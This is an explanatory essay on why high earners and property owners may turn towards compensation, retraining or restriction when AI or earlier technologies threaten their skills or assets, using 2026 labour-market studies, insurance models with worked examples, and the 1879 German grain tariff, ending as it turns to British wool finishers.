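# How wealthy groups change their views on state intervention when technology threatens their skills or property

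## Who is threatened, and what they can ask of government

People with high incomes or substantial property are more likely than others to hold a market-liberal position, which favours low taxes, little redistribution and few limits on trade, entry to occupations or new technology. Self-interest explains much of this, since they pay more tax, receive fewer benefits and have mostly done well under the existing rules. But when a new machine or, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) threatens their own work or property, some of them ask the state to step in. On that issue at least, they move towards an interventionist position, which supports state action to change market outcomes through compensation, investment or restriction.

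Political views don't simply follow interests. Some people support free markets on principle, even when they lose by it. Others see the threat and deal with it privately, by saving more or by buying shares in the firms that make the new technology. People's responses also depend a good deal on what kind of wealth they have.

### Three kinds of wealth

For high earners who live by skill, such as tax lawyers and radiologists, the main asset is know-how that took years and a lot of money to acquire. They can't sell half of it to spread the risk. Much of it is a specific asset, meaning a skill, licence or property worth much more in its present use than in any other. A radiologist who leaves medicine keeps a general education but loses most of the salary. Even those who keep their jobs may find that their skills lose value. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on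 Labor Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists the devaluation of skills gained through costly education among current concerns.

The owner of property tied to one use, such as a taxi licence or a field fit only for wheat, can lose faster. The property's price reflects the income buyers expect from it, so the price falls as soon as they expect less, perhaps years before the first customer leaves. Often part of that income is rent, meaning income above what the person or asset would earn under open competition. When a licence is valuable because the city issues few of them, almost all the income it yields is rent. Its owner already depends on a state rule, so asking for protection means asking the state to keep that rule.

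Someone with money spread across hundreds of companies, bonds and buildings has little reason to want a new technology slowed, because it may make up for losses on some holdings with gains on others. They also have some reason to fear the taxes that may follow from other people's losses.

Most wealthy people have more than one kind of asset. A surgeon may have a licence, a skill, a house and a pension fund full of technology shares, and the same invention can raise the value of some of these and lower the value of others. Income alone is therefore a poor guide to how a technology will affect someone, and a survey that sorts respondents only by income will group the surgeon with an heir who has a similar income.

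### Compensation, social investment and restriction

Compensation means money or services for people who lose from a change, such as unemployment benefit. It does not restrict the technology, and taxpayers or an insurance fund pay for it. Many unemployment schemes cap payments, so they replace a much smaller share of a lawyer's salary than of a cashier's, though a high earner might still value them for reasons described in models of insurance.

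Social investment is public spending on education, retraining and infrastructure that helps people adapt, such as state-funded courses for workers changing occupation. RAISE US, an American non-profit launched in June 2026, is attempting something similar with money from companies and foundations. It will pilot incentives for employers to retrain and redeploy workers, according to the Rockefeller Foundation (2026). *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the group started with more than $500 million and with partnerships in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its corporate partners include Amazon, Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic. Retraining may appeal to companies that sell AI partly because they can support it without accepting any limit on what they sell.

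Restrictions are rules or taxes that slow, limit or forbid the use of the technology itself. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of steam vehicles on public roads. A robot tax, which falls on firms that replace workers with machines or software, is also a restriction, although a government could spend the proceeds on compensation. Occupational licensing legally reserves certain work for approved people, so it can keep even a very good program from doing that work without mentioning the technology.

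A single scale from "less state" to "more state" is too crude. Imagine a dentist who wants lower income tax, a smaller welfare budget and a strict law on who may fit a crown. Averaging those answers would class the dentist as a moderate, alongside people who share none of these views. Interventions also differ in who pays for them. Compensation comes out of the government's budget, whereas customers pay for a restriction through higher prices. Someone who dislikes taxes and fears a competitor can therefore ask for a restriction that adds almost nothing to public spending.

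People who want a large role for the state also disagree about its form. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an essay by Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy. Sperling would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and argues against relying on cash payments to people who lose work. A survey question about "doing more for displaced workers" would not distinguish Sperling from a supporter of basic income.

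### How researchers measure the threat

Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to a technology as the share of its tasks that the technology could do or help with. For the United States, they usually start with O*NET, a Department of Labor database that breaks occupations into nearly 20,000 tasks. They score each task, combine the scores for each occupation, and match occupations to census surveys to see who does the work and what it pays.

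Methods differ in how they score tasks. Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors built the most common score, which is based on capability. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four scoring 1, two scoring 0.5 and four scoring 0, has an exposure of (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.5.

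Other researchers count actual use. In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) used data in which Anthropic had matched conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to O*NET tasks. Modifying existing software alone made up 2.68% of all requests. They weighted each task by how often people in the occupation perform it, so something a clinical psychologist does several times a day counts for more than something done once a year. They measured each occupation's share of all AI use, rather than the share of its tasks that AI could do.

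Estimates of who is exposed to AI depend on the measure used. In 2023 staff at the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, judged that AI would strongly affect the operation of vehicles and machinery. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found no requests to the chatbot Claude for that activity, but chatbot requests would not capture the use of driverless cars. A high exposure score also does not show whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that, other things equal, wages were lower where people used AI to automate tasks and higher where they used it as an assistant.

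Both the Pew ratings and the Claude data show exposure rising with schooling and pay. In the analysis by Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 30% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree held high-exposure jobs. Pew put the share at about 3% for workers who had not finished high school. The link with pay is positive but small after controlling for other characteristics.

Earlier automation threatened manual and clerical workers more than professionals. Industrial machinery replaced strength and dexterity. Conventional software needed someone to write the rules in advance, which suited payroll and filing far better than drafting a contract. Language models instead learn from examples of text and code, which are much of what professionals produce. The Burning Glass Institute, a US labour-market research group, similarly contrasts mechanisation, which replaced physical labour, with generative AI,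 which it expects to affect high-skilled professional work most.

Exposure to AI is still a poor predictor of who will lose. In McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 70% of employment in declining occupations could be in the bottom two fifths of the wage distribution, mainly in office support, retail and transport. That projection covers automation and other trends together, and depends on how fast firms adopt the technology. But it is consistent with high exposure among well-paid workers, if AI mostly assists them and replaces clerks.

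Perceived risk, or how likely workers think it is that technology will take their jobs, is only loosely connected to exposure and may matter more for their politics. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that generative AI would cost them their job within two years. The average answer was 21% among workers in more exposed occupations and 16% among those in less exposed ones. Among people who used AI at work, software developers put the risk at 26.4% and lawyers and judicial clerks at 10.9%, although the survey reached only 69 of the latter.

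High earners do not seem especially frightened in other polls. In June 2026 the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,533 people in the US workforce. According to the group's report, *AI at Work* (2026), 5% of high-wage workers expected AI to replace their job, compared with 10% of those earning under $50,000. Four in ten of those earning over $100,000 thought it would improve their job. In *It's You, Not Me* (2026), Tom Akana of the Philadelphia Fed asked employed people whether AI was affecting their own job and career opportunities. 27% agreed, while 63% said it was affecting the job market overall. People with postgraduate degrees were the only educational group in which more agreed than disagreed about their own job, and the margin was small.

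These results conflict less than they seem to. "Affecting" can mean helping, and the same person can be both hopeful and worried. A lawyer who thinks AI will probably improve the job, but sees a 15% chance of losing it, counts as an optimist in the Ipsos poll and still adds to the perceived risk of job loss when probabilities are averaged.

### The threat in 2026

Hartley and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys, with about 25,100 respondents in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. By comparison, workers surveyed by the New York Fed in 2024 saw a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within one year. People who used AI at work put the AI risk at 25%, compared with 18% for others, and each extra ten hours of weekly use was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher.

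The 20% average needs some care because the researchers asked all workers only in the last wave. Before that, they asked only people who used AI on the job. A minority with very high estimates also pulls the average up, since about 53% of non-users and 40% of users put their risk below 5%.

Hartley and colleagues then tested whether the fears matched events. They compared 85 groups of occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using the equation

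y(o,t) = α(o) + δ(t) + β × D(o) × Post(t) + ε(o,t)

Here y is an outcome, such as job postings, for occupation o in month t. α(o) accounts for lasting differences between occupations, and δ(t) accounts for changes that affect all occupations in the same month. D is exposure, Post equals 1 from December 2022 onwards, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest, β, measures the extra change in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT arrived.

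The main estimates show no statistically significant effect of AI exposure on job postings or job loss. Where exposure predicted ten percentage points more AI use, postings were 2.7% lower, with a margin of error that includes zero and excludes a fall of more than about 8%. The monthly rate at which workers moved from a job into unemployment was 0.14 points higher, which is also within the margin of error. These estimates would have revealed mass displacement but might have missed a moderate rise in job loss, because the margin extends to 0.37 points, a third of the base rate of about 1.1%. When exposure was instead scored by actual AI use, postings fell by about 11%, a statistically significant drop. The researchers distrust that result because firms already cutting costs may be the ones that push AI hardest.

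The larger limitation is that the postings data end in February 2025 and the layoff data in November 2025, so the test does not cover the more capable systems that firms adopted in 2026.

In the November 2026 report *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would imply. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The missing workers are mostly people firms never hired. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the wider economy it was almost unchanged.

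The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment, about 31.9 million, and the roughly 33.4 million expected if the 2005–19 trend had continued. A different base period would give a different gap. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject, since it exists to fund retraining and counts AI companies among its partners. Still, Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that finance, information, and professional and business services together added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have since lost 19,000 a month. Sectors like these have seldom shrunk outside recessions.

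So the two studies can both be right. Hartley and colleagues can separate the effect of AI from shocks that hit every occupation alike, but their layoff figures leave out people who were never hired. The Burning Glass report covers 2026 and captures hiring that didn't happen, but it can't show how much of the shortfall AI caused.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, and found no economy-wide displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of less-exposed peers, compared with 15% a year earlier. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this result descriptive, not causal. The gap narrows when they control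 for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) similarly found initial employment down 5 percentage points and earnings down 13% among the most AI-exposed new graduates.

The people with high incomes to defend are mostly the experienced workers in these data. Through mid-2026 most of them still had their jobs, while opportunities were shrinking for their junior colleagues and, in many cases, their children. If they have begun to ask the state for protection, it is mainly because of what they expect to happen to them.

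## Why a high earner may want more intervention as job risk rises

People value insurance before anything has gone wrong, so a well-paid worker may want different policies as soon as their job looks less safe. Economists and political scientists developed this idea in stages, starting from a model without risk.

### Income without risk

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, wanted to explain why government spending had grown for decades. In their model, people differ only in productivity, and so in what they earn. The government takes a flat share t of all earnings and pays everyone the same amount. Voters take into account that higher taxes lead people to work less. The model has no capital and no uncertainty.

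Under majority rule the voter with the median income decides the outcome, and that voter picks the tax at which

ȳ + t × (dȳ/dt) − y = 0

Here ȳ is average income and y is the voter's own. A slightly higher tax costs the voter an amount proportional to y and brings in revenue proportional to ȳ, minus what is lost because people work less. Someone who earns 200 where the average is 80 pays 2 for each percentage point of tax and gets back at most 0.8. Any tax leaves this voter worse off, and everyone who earns the average or more prefers a tax of zero. In this model, two lawyers who earn the same today want the same policy, even if one has a job for life and the other may lose everything next year.

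Another problem with Meltzer and Richard's model is that it leaves out capital, which matters when the subject is wealthy people. Meltzer and Richard acknowledge that some retired people favour more redistribution but low taxes on property and investment income. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, reports that US state data contradict the model's prediction that inequality enlarges government, and adds capital income to the theory.

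### Welfare as insurance

Moene and Wallerstein (2001), in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution*, added the risk of losing one's income. Their model includes people permanently outside the labour market, wage earners who may lose their jobs, and high earners. The government sets a tax rate and decides how to divide the revenue between people with jobs and people without earnings. Even a selfish wage earner will support some help for people without earnings, because he or she may need it later.

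When welfare serves as insurance, a better-paid worker has a reason to want less of it, because they pay more tax for the same benefit, and a reason to want more, because they have more to lose. The balance depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra money falls as a person gets richer. When it equals 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling a person's consumption halves the value to them of an extra unit of money. If benefits go only to people without earnings, the two effects then cancel out. Above 1, where Moene and Wallerstein place most empirical estimates, workers want more of this insurance as their pay rises, so long as their risk stays the same. If most of the money goes to people with jobs, it provides little insurance, and workers want less of it as their pay rises, as in Meltzer and Richard's model.

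Moene and Wallerstein used this to explain why unequal countries may spend less on people who lose their earnings. They focused less on high earners and set their risk of job loss to zero "for simplicity". High earners in the model therefore always want less welfare spending than wage earners. The results also hold for more general distributions of risk, but only if lower-paid workers face at least as much risk as better-paid ones. That condition would not hold if a technology threatened professionals more than cleaners.

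### A professional with something to lose

Suppose a professional earns a wage of 200 and an untaxed capital income of 100. Wages average 80 per head of the workforce. The government taxes all wages at rate t and divides the money equally among the tenth of the workforce whom technology has displaced. Revenue is 80t per head of the workforce, so each displaced person receives 80t / 0.1, or 800t.

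The professional expects to be displaced with probability p. Income is 300 − 200t with the job and 100 + 800t without it. With logarithmic utility, the professional wants the tax that maximises

(1 − p) × ln(300 − 200t) + p × ln(100 + 800t)

At the best tax rate, the expected cost of paying slightly more while in work equals the expected gain from receiving slightly more after displacement:

200(1 − p) / (300 − 200t) = 800p / (100 + 800t)

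Cross-multiplying and dividing by 200 gives 4p(300 − 200t) = (1 − p)(100 + 800t). Both sides contain −800pt, which cancels. That leaves 800t = 1,300p − 100, or

t = 1.625p − 0.125

For any risk below about 7.7%, the formula gives a negative tax. The government can't levy one here, so the professional prefers no tax.

| Own risk of displacement | Preferred tax on wages | Income with the job | Income if displaced |
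|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.75% | 292.5 | 130 |
| 20% | 20% | 260 | 260 |

In every row, the professional has the same values and utility function and cares about no one else. Only the risk differs, yet polls taken before and after it rose from 5% to 20% would show a change from opposing any such tax to supporting a large one.

At a 20% risk of displacement, the professional wants full insurance because the price is exactly fair. Each 200 of tax paid while in work buys 800 after displacement, and keeping the job is four times as likely as losing it. At lower risks the professional loses money on the policy on average, since they pay far more than the typical worker for the same benefit. At 10% they still want a little insurance, because a fall in income from 300 to 100 would hurt so much.

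A professional whose job risk is below 7.7% wants no tax, so one whose risk rises from 2% to 7% may worry more without changing their preference. The preferred tax also depends heavily on capital income. Without capital income, it would equal the job risk whatever the wage, so a 10% risk would mean a 10% tax. With capital income of 160 instead of 100, the same risk would mean no tax, which is why shares can work as a hedge.

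Who receives the money matters as much. If the government paid everyone 80t, the professional would want no tax until the risk passed one third. If technology displaced a fifth of the workforce instead of a tenth, each displaced person would get only 400t. A professional with a 20% risk would then prefer a 10% tax, half the earlier rate, even if average wages held up. So a shock that hits many occupations at once makes insurance more necessary but also more expensive. The example leaves out the effect of taxes on work, which Meltzer and Richard included. That effect would lower the preferred rate further.

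### Skills that few jobs use

A tax lawyer whose speciality disappears probably won't stay unemployed for good. A likelier outcome is other work at much lower pay. Iversen and Soskice (2001), in *An Asset Theory of Social Policy Preferences*, built their model around this possibility. Their worker may have a job that uses both general and specific skills and pays sg, a job that uses only the general skills and pays g, or no job. Expected utility is

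V = α × u(sg) + β × u(g) + γ × u(R)

α, β and γ are the chances of being in each position, R is a flat government transfer, and u turns income after taxes and transfers into utility. The number s measures how much the specific skills add to pay. If s equals 1, the worker has none and earns the same in any job. In the main version of the model people with jobs receive R as well, so it cushions a fall in pay and not only a spell out of work.

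The central result is that, of two people with the same expected income, the one with more specific skills wants a higher flat payment (R), even if both are only slightly averse to risk. For example, ignoring unemployment, a generalist might earn 100 in any job, while a specialist has an 80% chance of earning 110 and a 20% chance of earning 60. Both have an expected income of 100, but a flat payment is worth more to the specialist because it helps most when pay has dropped to 60.

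Iversen and Soskice showed that the two earlier models are special cases of theirs, which let them compare all three with one equation:

R = k + b × y + c × s

Meltzer and Richard's theory implies that support for social spending falls as expected income rises, while Moene and Wallerstein's simple insurance model implies that it grows. In both, skill specificity has no effect. In surveys from 11 democracies in the 1990s, a rise of one standard deviation in income went with a fall in support of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and an equal rise in skill specificity went with an increase of about the same size. High earners therefore wanted less social spending on average, contrary to the insurance model, but specialised skills could offset the effect of a high income.

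Professionals may not count as specialists by this standard. Three of the four measures that Iversen and Soskice used divide specialisation by a worker's skill level or education, so a surgeon, who is both very specialised and very educated, may score below a machine operator. This adjustment makes sense if a general education protects people from unemployment, but less sense if the question is whether that education would get the surgeon another job paying 200.

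Emmenegger (2009), in *Specificity versus replaceability*, compares Iversen and Soskice's theory with the sociologist John Goldthorpe's, in which workers want more job protection when employers can replace them more easily. On Goldthorpe's account, senior specialists have often been safe because few people could do their work. If software becomes able to do that work, their skills will be as specialised as before, but they will be easier to replace. Both theories then point towards a stronger demand for protection.

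### When risk and income stop moving together

For most of the last century, the people most likely to lose their jobs also tended to be badly paid. Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger (2012) argue in *Insecure Alliances* that support for welfare is broader, and opinion less polarised, when the poor and the insecure are less often the same people. Comparisons of unemployment insurance across countries, and of programmes within the United States, fitted their prediction.

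Suppose that 50 of 100 workers are low-paid and 30 face a high risk of losing their jobs. Low pay and job risk are each a reason to support unemployment benefits. If all 30 at-risk workers are low-paid, 30 people have both reasons, 20 have one and 50 have none. If 15 of the 30 are well paid instead, 15 people have both reasons, 50 have one and 35 have none. The share with at least one reason rises from 50% to 65%, although the average wage and the number of at-risk workers are unchanged. The supporters are also more mixed in income, and fewer of them have both reasons.

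Rehm (2010), in *Risk Inequality and the Polarized American Electorate*, calls people like the 15 well-paid workers at risk "cross-pressured", because their income inclines them towards the Republicans and their risk of losing it inclines them towards the Democrats. They may become moderates. They may also look for a policy that offers protection without much taxation, which neither party usually offers.

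AI may be loosening the tie between low pay and high risk, though the evidence so far measures exposure. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it is for AI to learn an occupation's tasks through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The average score is 34.2 for workers in the lowest pay decile, peaks at 42.7 in the eighth, and is 39.0 in the highest. Mid-level staff score 42.9 and executives 34.2. On this measure, well-paid professionals below executive level would have the most reason to change their minds about state intervention. But an exposed professional with savings and a strong reputation may be safer than a clerk with a lower score.

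### Why a restriction may be worth more than a benefit

In all of these models, the government can tax and pay out money but can't slow the technology down. A well-paid worker may prefer slowing the technology to receiving benefits, because most benefit schemes cap payments.

For example, a professional might earn a wage of 200, face a 20% risk of losing it, and have a benefit capped at 40. Losing the job would cost 160 after the benefit, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 160, or 32. If a rule limiting the technology replaced the benefit, halved the risk and raised prices enough to cost the professional 5, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 200 + 5, or 25. With both the rule and the benefit, it would be 0.1 × 160 + 5, or 21.

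A worker with a wage of 50 and the same risk would choose differently. The table is based on the assumption that higher prices cost each worker 2.5% of their wage, and it excludes the taxes that pay for the benefit.

| Policy | Expected loss, wage of 200 | Expected loss, wage of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 10 |
| Benefit only | 32 | 2 |
| Rule only | 25 | 6.25 |
| Benefit and rule | 21 | 2.25 |

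The benefit replaces 80% of the lower wage and 20% of the higher one. The low-paid worker does best with the benefit alone, whereas the professional gains more from the rule than from the benefit. If the cap were above 75, the professional would also prefer the benefit. Earnings-related unemployment insurance could therefore weaken professionals' demand for restriction, although other taxpayers may object to paying for it.

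Expected losses treat every unit of money as equally valuable, but a risk-averse person values each unit more when they have less. With logarithmic utility and 100 of capital income, as in the earlier example, the professional still slightly prefers the rule alone, which is worth as much to them as a certain income of about 263, to the benefit alone, which is worth about 258. Without any other income, a displaced professional would have nothing under the rule alone, so even a small benefit would be very valuable. Such a person should want both the benefit and the rule.

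The calculation also depends on few other professions winning similar rules. If two more did, this professional would pay another 10 in higher prices and have an expected loss of 35, which is larger than the loss with the benefit alone. Each profession has an incentive to ask for an exception, though all of them may be worse off if everyone gets one. Whether a profession can get an exception also depends on its members' collective power to block change.

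Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Preferred policy responses to technological change*, reach a similar expectation for a different reason. They argue that high earners may fear a steeper relative fall in income than other workers, and so should move towards compensation and protection when they feel at risk. They expect threatened workers to favour social investment less, because retraining may fail and some employers see attendance at a training scheme as a bad sign, while a cash benefit is certain. A robot tax might appeal more, partly because workers who have lost their jobs are unlikely to pay it.

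Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, argue that protection lets people keep their jobs, identities and social surroundings. People who stand to lose from new technology may therefore prefer protection even when it costs society more than compensation would. In Spain, they found that worried workers wanted technology slowed but showed little sign of wanting more compensation, which fits poorly with theories that treat insurance as the main motive.

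### Self-interest and values

The formula for the preferred tax assumes that the professional knows p. Few people do, but the formula can use the risk they believe they face, because a mistaken belief affects preferences just as an accurate one does. Lawyers reported an average risk of about 11% to Hartley and colleagues, and software developers reported about 26%. In the example, those beliefs would produce preferred taxes of about 5% and 30%. A professional who faces a true risk of 20% but believes it is 5% would want no tax.

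This keeps the theory viable, but it can no longer be used to predict anyone's politics from their occupation alone. Gallego and colleagues point out that researchers have often assumed that workers at risk are worried without measuring whether they are. Workers may also notice that employers value their skills less without knowing why. They would then have a reason to want compensation but no particular reason to want limits on technology.

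Many high earners oppose redistribution because they think it unjust or wasteful. A theory of insurance leaves out this ideological objection, but it can be added. Suppose the professional in the first example dislikes redistribution enough to give up 5 a year to avoid it. At a risk of 10%, having the preferred tax instead of none is worth about as much as 0.9 of extra certain income, so the professional still opposes the tax. At 20% it is worth about 19, which is enough for the professional to support it. Someone can hold sincere principles and still respond to self-interest, with the principles determining how large a threat must be before their position changes. That would also explain why mild anxiety about AI might leave market-liberal views unchanged.

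A survey answer or a single vote almost never changes a tax rate, so someone who values principle at 5 and insurance at 19 gives up almost nothing by voting on principle. Self-interest should therefore be clearer where a person's action is more likely to affect the outcome, as when a few thousand members of a professional body decide what to lobby for. Supporters of a narrow restriction can also present it as a matter of safety or quality, which makes it easier to reconcile with free-market principles than a general tax.

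Iversen and Soskice tried to separate the two motives statistically by comparing people who supported similar parties. The link between specific skills and support for social spending remained, which is decent evidence that ideology doesn't fully explain it. But if risk influences which party people support, as Rehm argues, holding party constant hides part of its effect. The comparison could also overstate the effect of skills, because cautious people may choose specialised, protected careers and also like a generous welfare state, in which case the skills didn't cause the opinion.

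Jobs also provide status and a sense of purpose, which no transfer in these models replaces. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. He works at the AI developer Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. Among high-income workers, 22% would refuse to leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. If the professional in the second example values the job itself at 50 on top of the wage, the expected loss becomes 42 with the benefit alone and 30 with the rule alone, so the rule's advantage grows from 7 to 12.

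But this doesn't show that status matters especially to the wealthy, because Jacobs found non-monetary attachment to work spread evenly across incomes, with 21% of low-income workers also refusing the 120% offer. People who worked mainly for status asked for the least money to leave, a median of 60% of salary, compared with 70% for those who worked mainly for pay and 80% for those who valued the work for its own sake. More than half of the status-driven group said they would start a business or look for another job. A professional who can find prestige elsewhere may accept compensation more readily than one who loves the work. However, the question was about leaving voluntarily, and being replaced by a machine lowers a worker's status in a way that accepting a generous offer does not.

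Concern for other people is the explanation hardest to distinguish from self-interest. Moene and Wallerstein note that altruism would enter their model as a greater weight on the wellbeing of people without earnings. A higher risk of losing one's own earnings also increases that weight. Support for better unemployment benefits therefore doesn't show whether a professional fears losing their job or cares about people who have lost theirs. If altruism is constant, it can't explain a change of view when the risk rises, but watching colleagues lose their jobs can increase both sympathy and fear. To separate the two, a researcher would need to change one without the other, for instance by telling some lawyers about job losses among lawyers and others about equally severe losses among translators.

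## German grain estates and British textile workers

Whether a group gets protection from a new technology depends largely on its political power. In the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap foreign grain to Germany. The large landowners of eastern Prussia, who had until then supported free trade, obtained a tariff within a few years. Seven decades earlier, skilled British wool workers had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against the machines that did their work, but Parliament repealed the laws.

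The groups differed in wealth and in the threat they faced, as well as in power. The Prussian estate owners were rich and stood to lose the value of their land. The threat to them came through trade rather than automation, since no machine took over the running of an estate. The British workers were skilled and well paid by the standards of their trade, but they were not rich, and machines competed with them directly.

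### Why the Junkers gave up free trade

The Junkers were Prussia's landed nobility, and their largest estates lay east of the river Elbe. The eastern estates grew rye, the main grain in German bread. *Junkers, Grain, and War* (St John, 2021) summarises the classic account of Junker politics, which the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron published in 1943.

*Protection in Germany* (Dawson, 1904) notes that Prussia fed itself and exported grain freely early in the nineteenth century. A duty on imported grain doesn't help exporters when nobody is trying to sell foreign grain in their home market, and they have reason to oppose duties on the iron and tools they buy. According to *International Trade, Domestic Coalitions, and Liberty* (Gourevitch, 1977), the great landowners joined the wholesale merchants and the central bureaucracy in opposing protective tariffs until 1873.

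Then it became much cheaper to grow grain far away and ship it to Europe. Reapers and new kinds of wheat made huge farms profitable on the plains of North America, Argentina, Australia and Russia. Railways took the harvest to the ports, and steamships took it across the sea. Britain had abolished its main grain duties, the Corn Laws, in 1846, but its farmers suffered little for a quarter of a century because the world had too little spare grain and too few ships to carry it.

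Wheat prices began to fall sharply in 1875, and Gourevitch reports that the Junkers switched to protection very quickly. They had never objected to railways themselves. *The political reception of innovations* (Frieden and Silve, 2021) lists railways and mechanical reapers among the inventions that benefit landowners. These inventions benefited landowners on the American plains, but they exposed Prussian estates to competitors with better and cheaper land.

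Another option for German farmers was to stop growing grain, import it cheaply as animal feed, and sell meat and dairy products to the growing cities, as Denmark did. The Danish state helped by organising cooperatives, providing technology and lending money, an early form of social investment. Many of the smaller farms in western and southern Germany could have done the same. But dairy and livestock farming worked best in small units run by their owners or by long-term tenants. The eastern estates had poor soil and relied on landless labourers, so the Junkers, whose land and social position were both specific assets, would have had to break up their holdings and lose their authority over the labourers and local life.

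### The tariff of 1879

Iron and steel makers began to organise first, forming a national association in 1874, and by 1876 most chambers of commerce had moved away from free trade. Steelmakers wanted high iron prices and cheap food, which kept wages down, while the Junkers wanted high grain prices and cheap iron. Gourevitch points out that no major economic group in Germany wanted high duties on both iron and grain. Each side accepted the other's duty in exchange for its own, a bargain historians call the marriage of iron and rye.

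The German parliament, the Reichstag, passed the tariff on 12 July 1879, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *No more free trade*. It put a duty of 1 mark on every 100 kg of imported wheat or rye. Parliament raised this to 3 marks in 1885 and 5 in 1887. *Die Not der Landwirtschaft* ("The Plight of Agriculture"), a German account of these duties, reports that Chancellor Otto von Bismarck had once reassured doubters that not even the maddest landowner would dream of a 3-mark duty.

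The duty increases followed further falls in freight costs and grain prices. Suppose imported grain costs 20 marks per 100 kg and a 1-mark duty lets German farmers charge 21. If the import price drops to 17, they can charge only 18 and are worse off than before the duty existed. A 5-mark duty would let them charge 22.

The gain also depended on how much grain a farm sold. If the 5-mark duty raised prices by its full amount, an estate selling 500 tonnes a year would earn an extra 25,000 marks, and a smallholder selling 2 tonnes an extra 100. At an interest rate of 4%, buyers who expected the duty to last would pay 625,000 marks more for the estate. Workers who bought bread paid for this, as did farmers who bought more grain than they sold.

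The tariff the landowners wanted restricted trade, not the use of a technology. It also raised revenue, which mattered a great deal to Bismarck because the new German Empire relied on payments from its member states and he wanted it to have its own income. Dawson concludes that Bismarck planned only to raise money until 1878, when protectionists in the Reichstag pushed him further. Bismarck had negotiated a free-trade treaty with France in 1862, but he later told parliament that he had held no views on trade at the time.

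### How far the landowners' power explains it

The Junkers had great influence for their numbers. They held senior posts in the army, the civil service and the courts, and Prussia's voting system gave extra weight to people with property. The groups on the other side of the tariff dispute were makers of finished goods, shippers, shopkeepers, many workers and the farmers best placed to modernise. Gourevitch thinks a low-tariff alliance of these groups may have had a majority of the electorate. Low-tariff policy prevailed for a few years after 1890, when a new chancellor, Caprivi, negotiated lower duties. But he had few friends at court or in the army, and the protectionists soon regained control.

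The landowners had voters' support as well as connections. In 1878 the liberal parties lost the majority they had defended a year earlier. *The German Elections in the 1870s* (Lehmann-Hasemeyer 2010) attributes the swing towards protection to farming-sector voters who changed sides, not to first-time voters. The landowners had told small farmers that all of agriculture shared one interest. A tariff did help small farmers immediately, but the shared interest was doubtful in the long run, since many of them would probably have done better on the Danish path.

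Something similar happened in Sweden, where only the largest farmers supported protection in the spring election of 1887, according to *The political economy of agricultural protection* (Lehmann and Volckart, 2011). By the autumn, smallholders and middling farmers had joined them, although they did not specialise in the products that imports threatened. Owners of capital favoured free trade in both elections. The Swedish rich therefore split by the kind of wealth they had, and those with the most grain to sell supported protection first.

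Zussman (2002), in *The Rise of German Protectionism in The 1870s*, disputes the usual explanation of the 1879 tariff, which is that falling grain prices caused it. He argues that the indemnity France paid Germany after losing the war of 1870–71 did more to bring about the tariff, by unbalancing the German economy. If he is right, the landowners joined a movement that other groups had started because of their own troubles, which would fit with the steelmakers having organised first. His argument does not cover the tariff increases of 1885 and 1887, which came while grain prices were still falling and are harder to explain without the landowners.

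The speed with which the Junkers abandoned free trade suggests that most of them had supported it more out of self-interest than principle. But free-market ideas were also less established in Germany than in Britain, where decades of public argument had led up to the repeal of the Corn Laws. A smaller threat may therefore have been enough to change minds in Prussia.

### Wool finishers and the old statutes

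Finishing was the last stage in making woollen cloth. Workers called croppers in Yorkshire and shearmen in the west of England raised the nap, or fuzzy surface, with prickly teasel heads, then cut it level with enormous hand shears. A slip could ruin an expensive piece of cloth, so employers paid well for experienced men. But these men still lived on wages, and few could vote.

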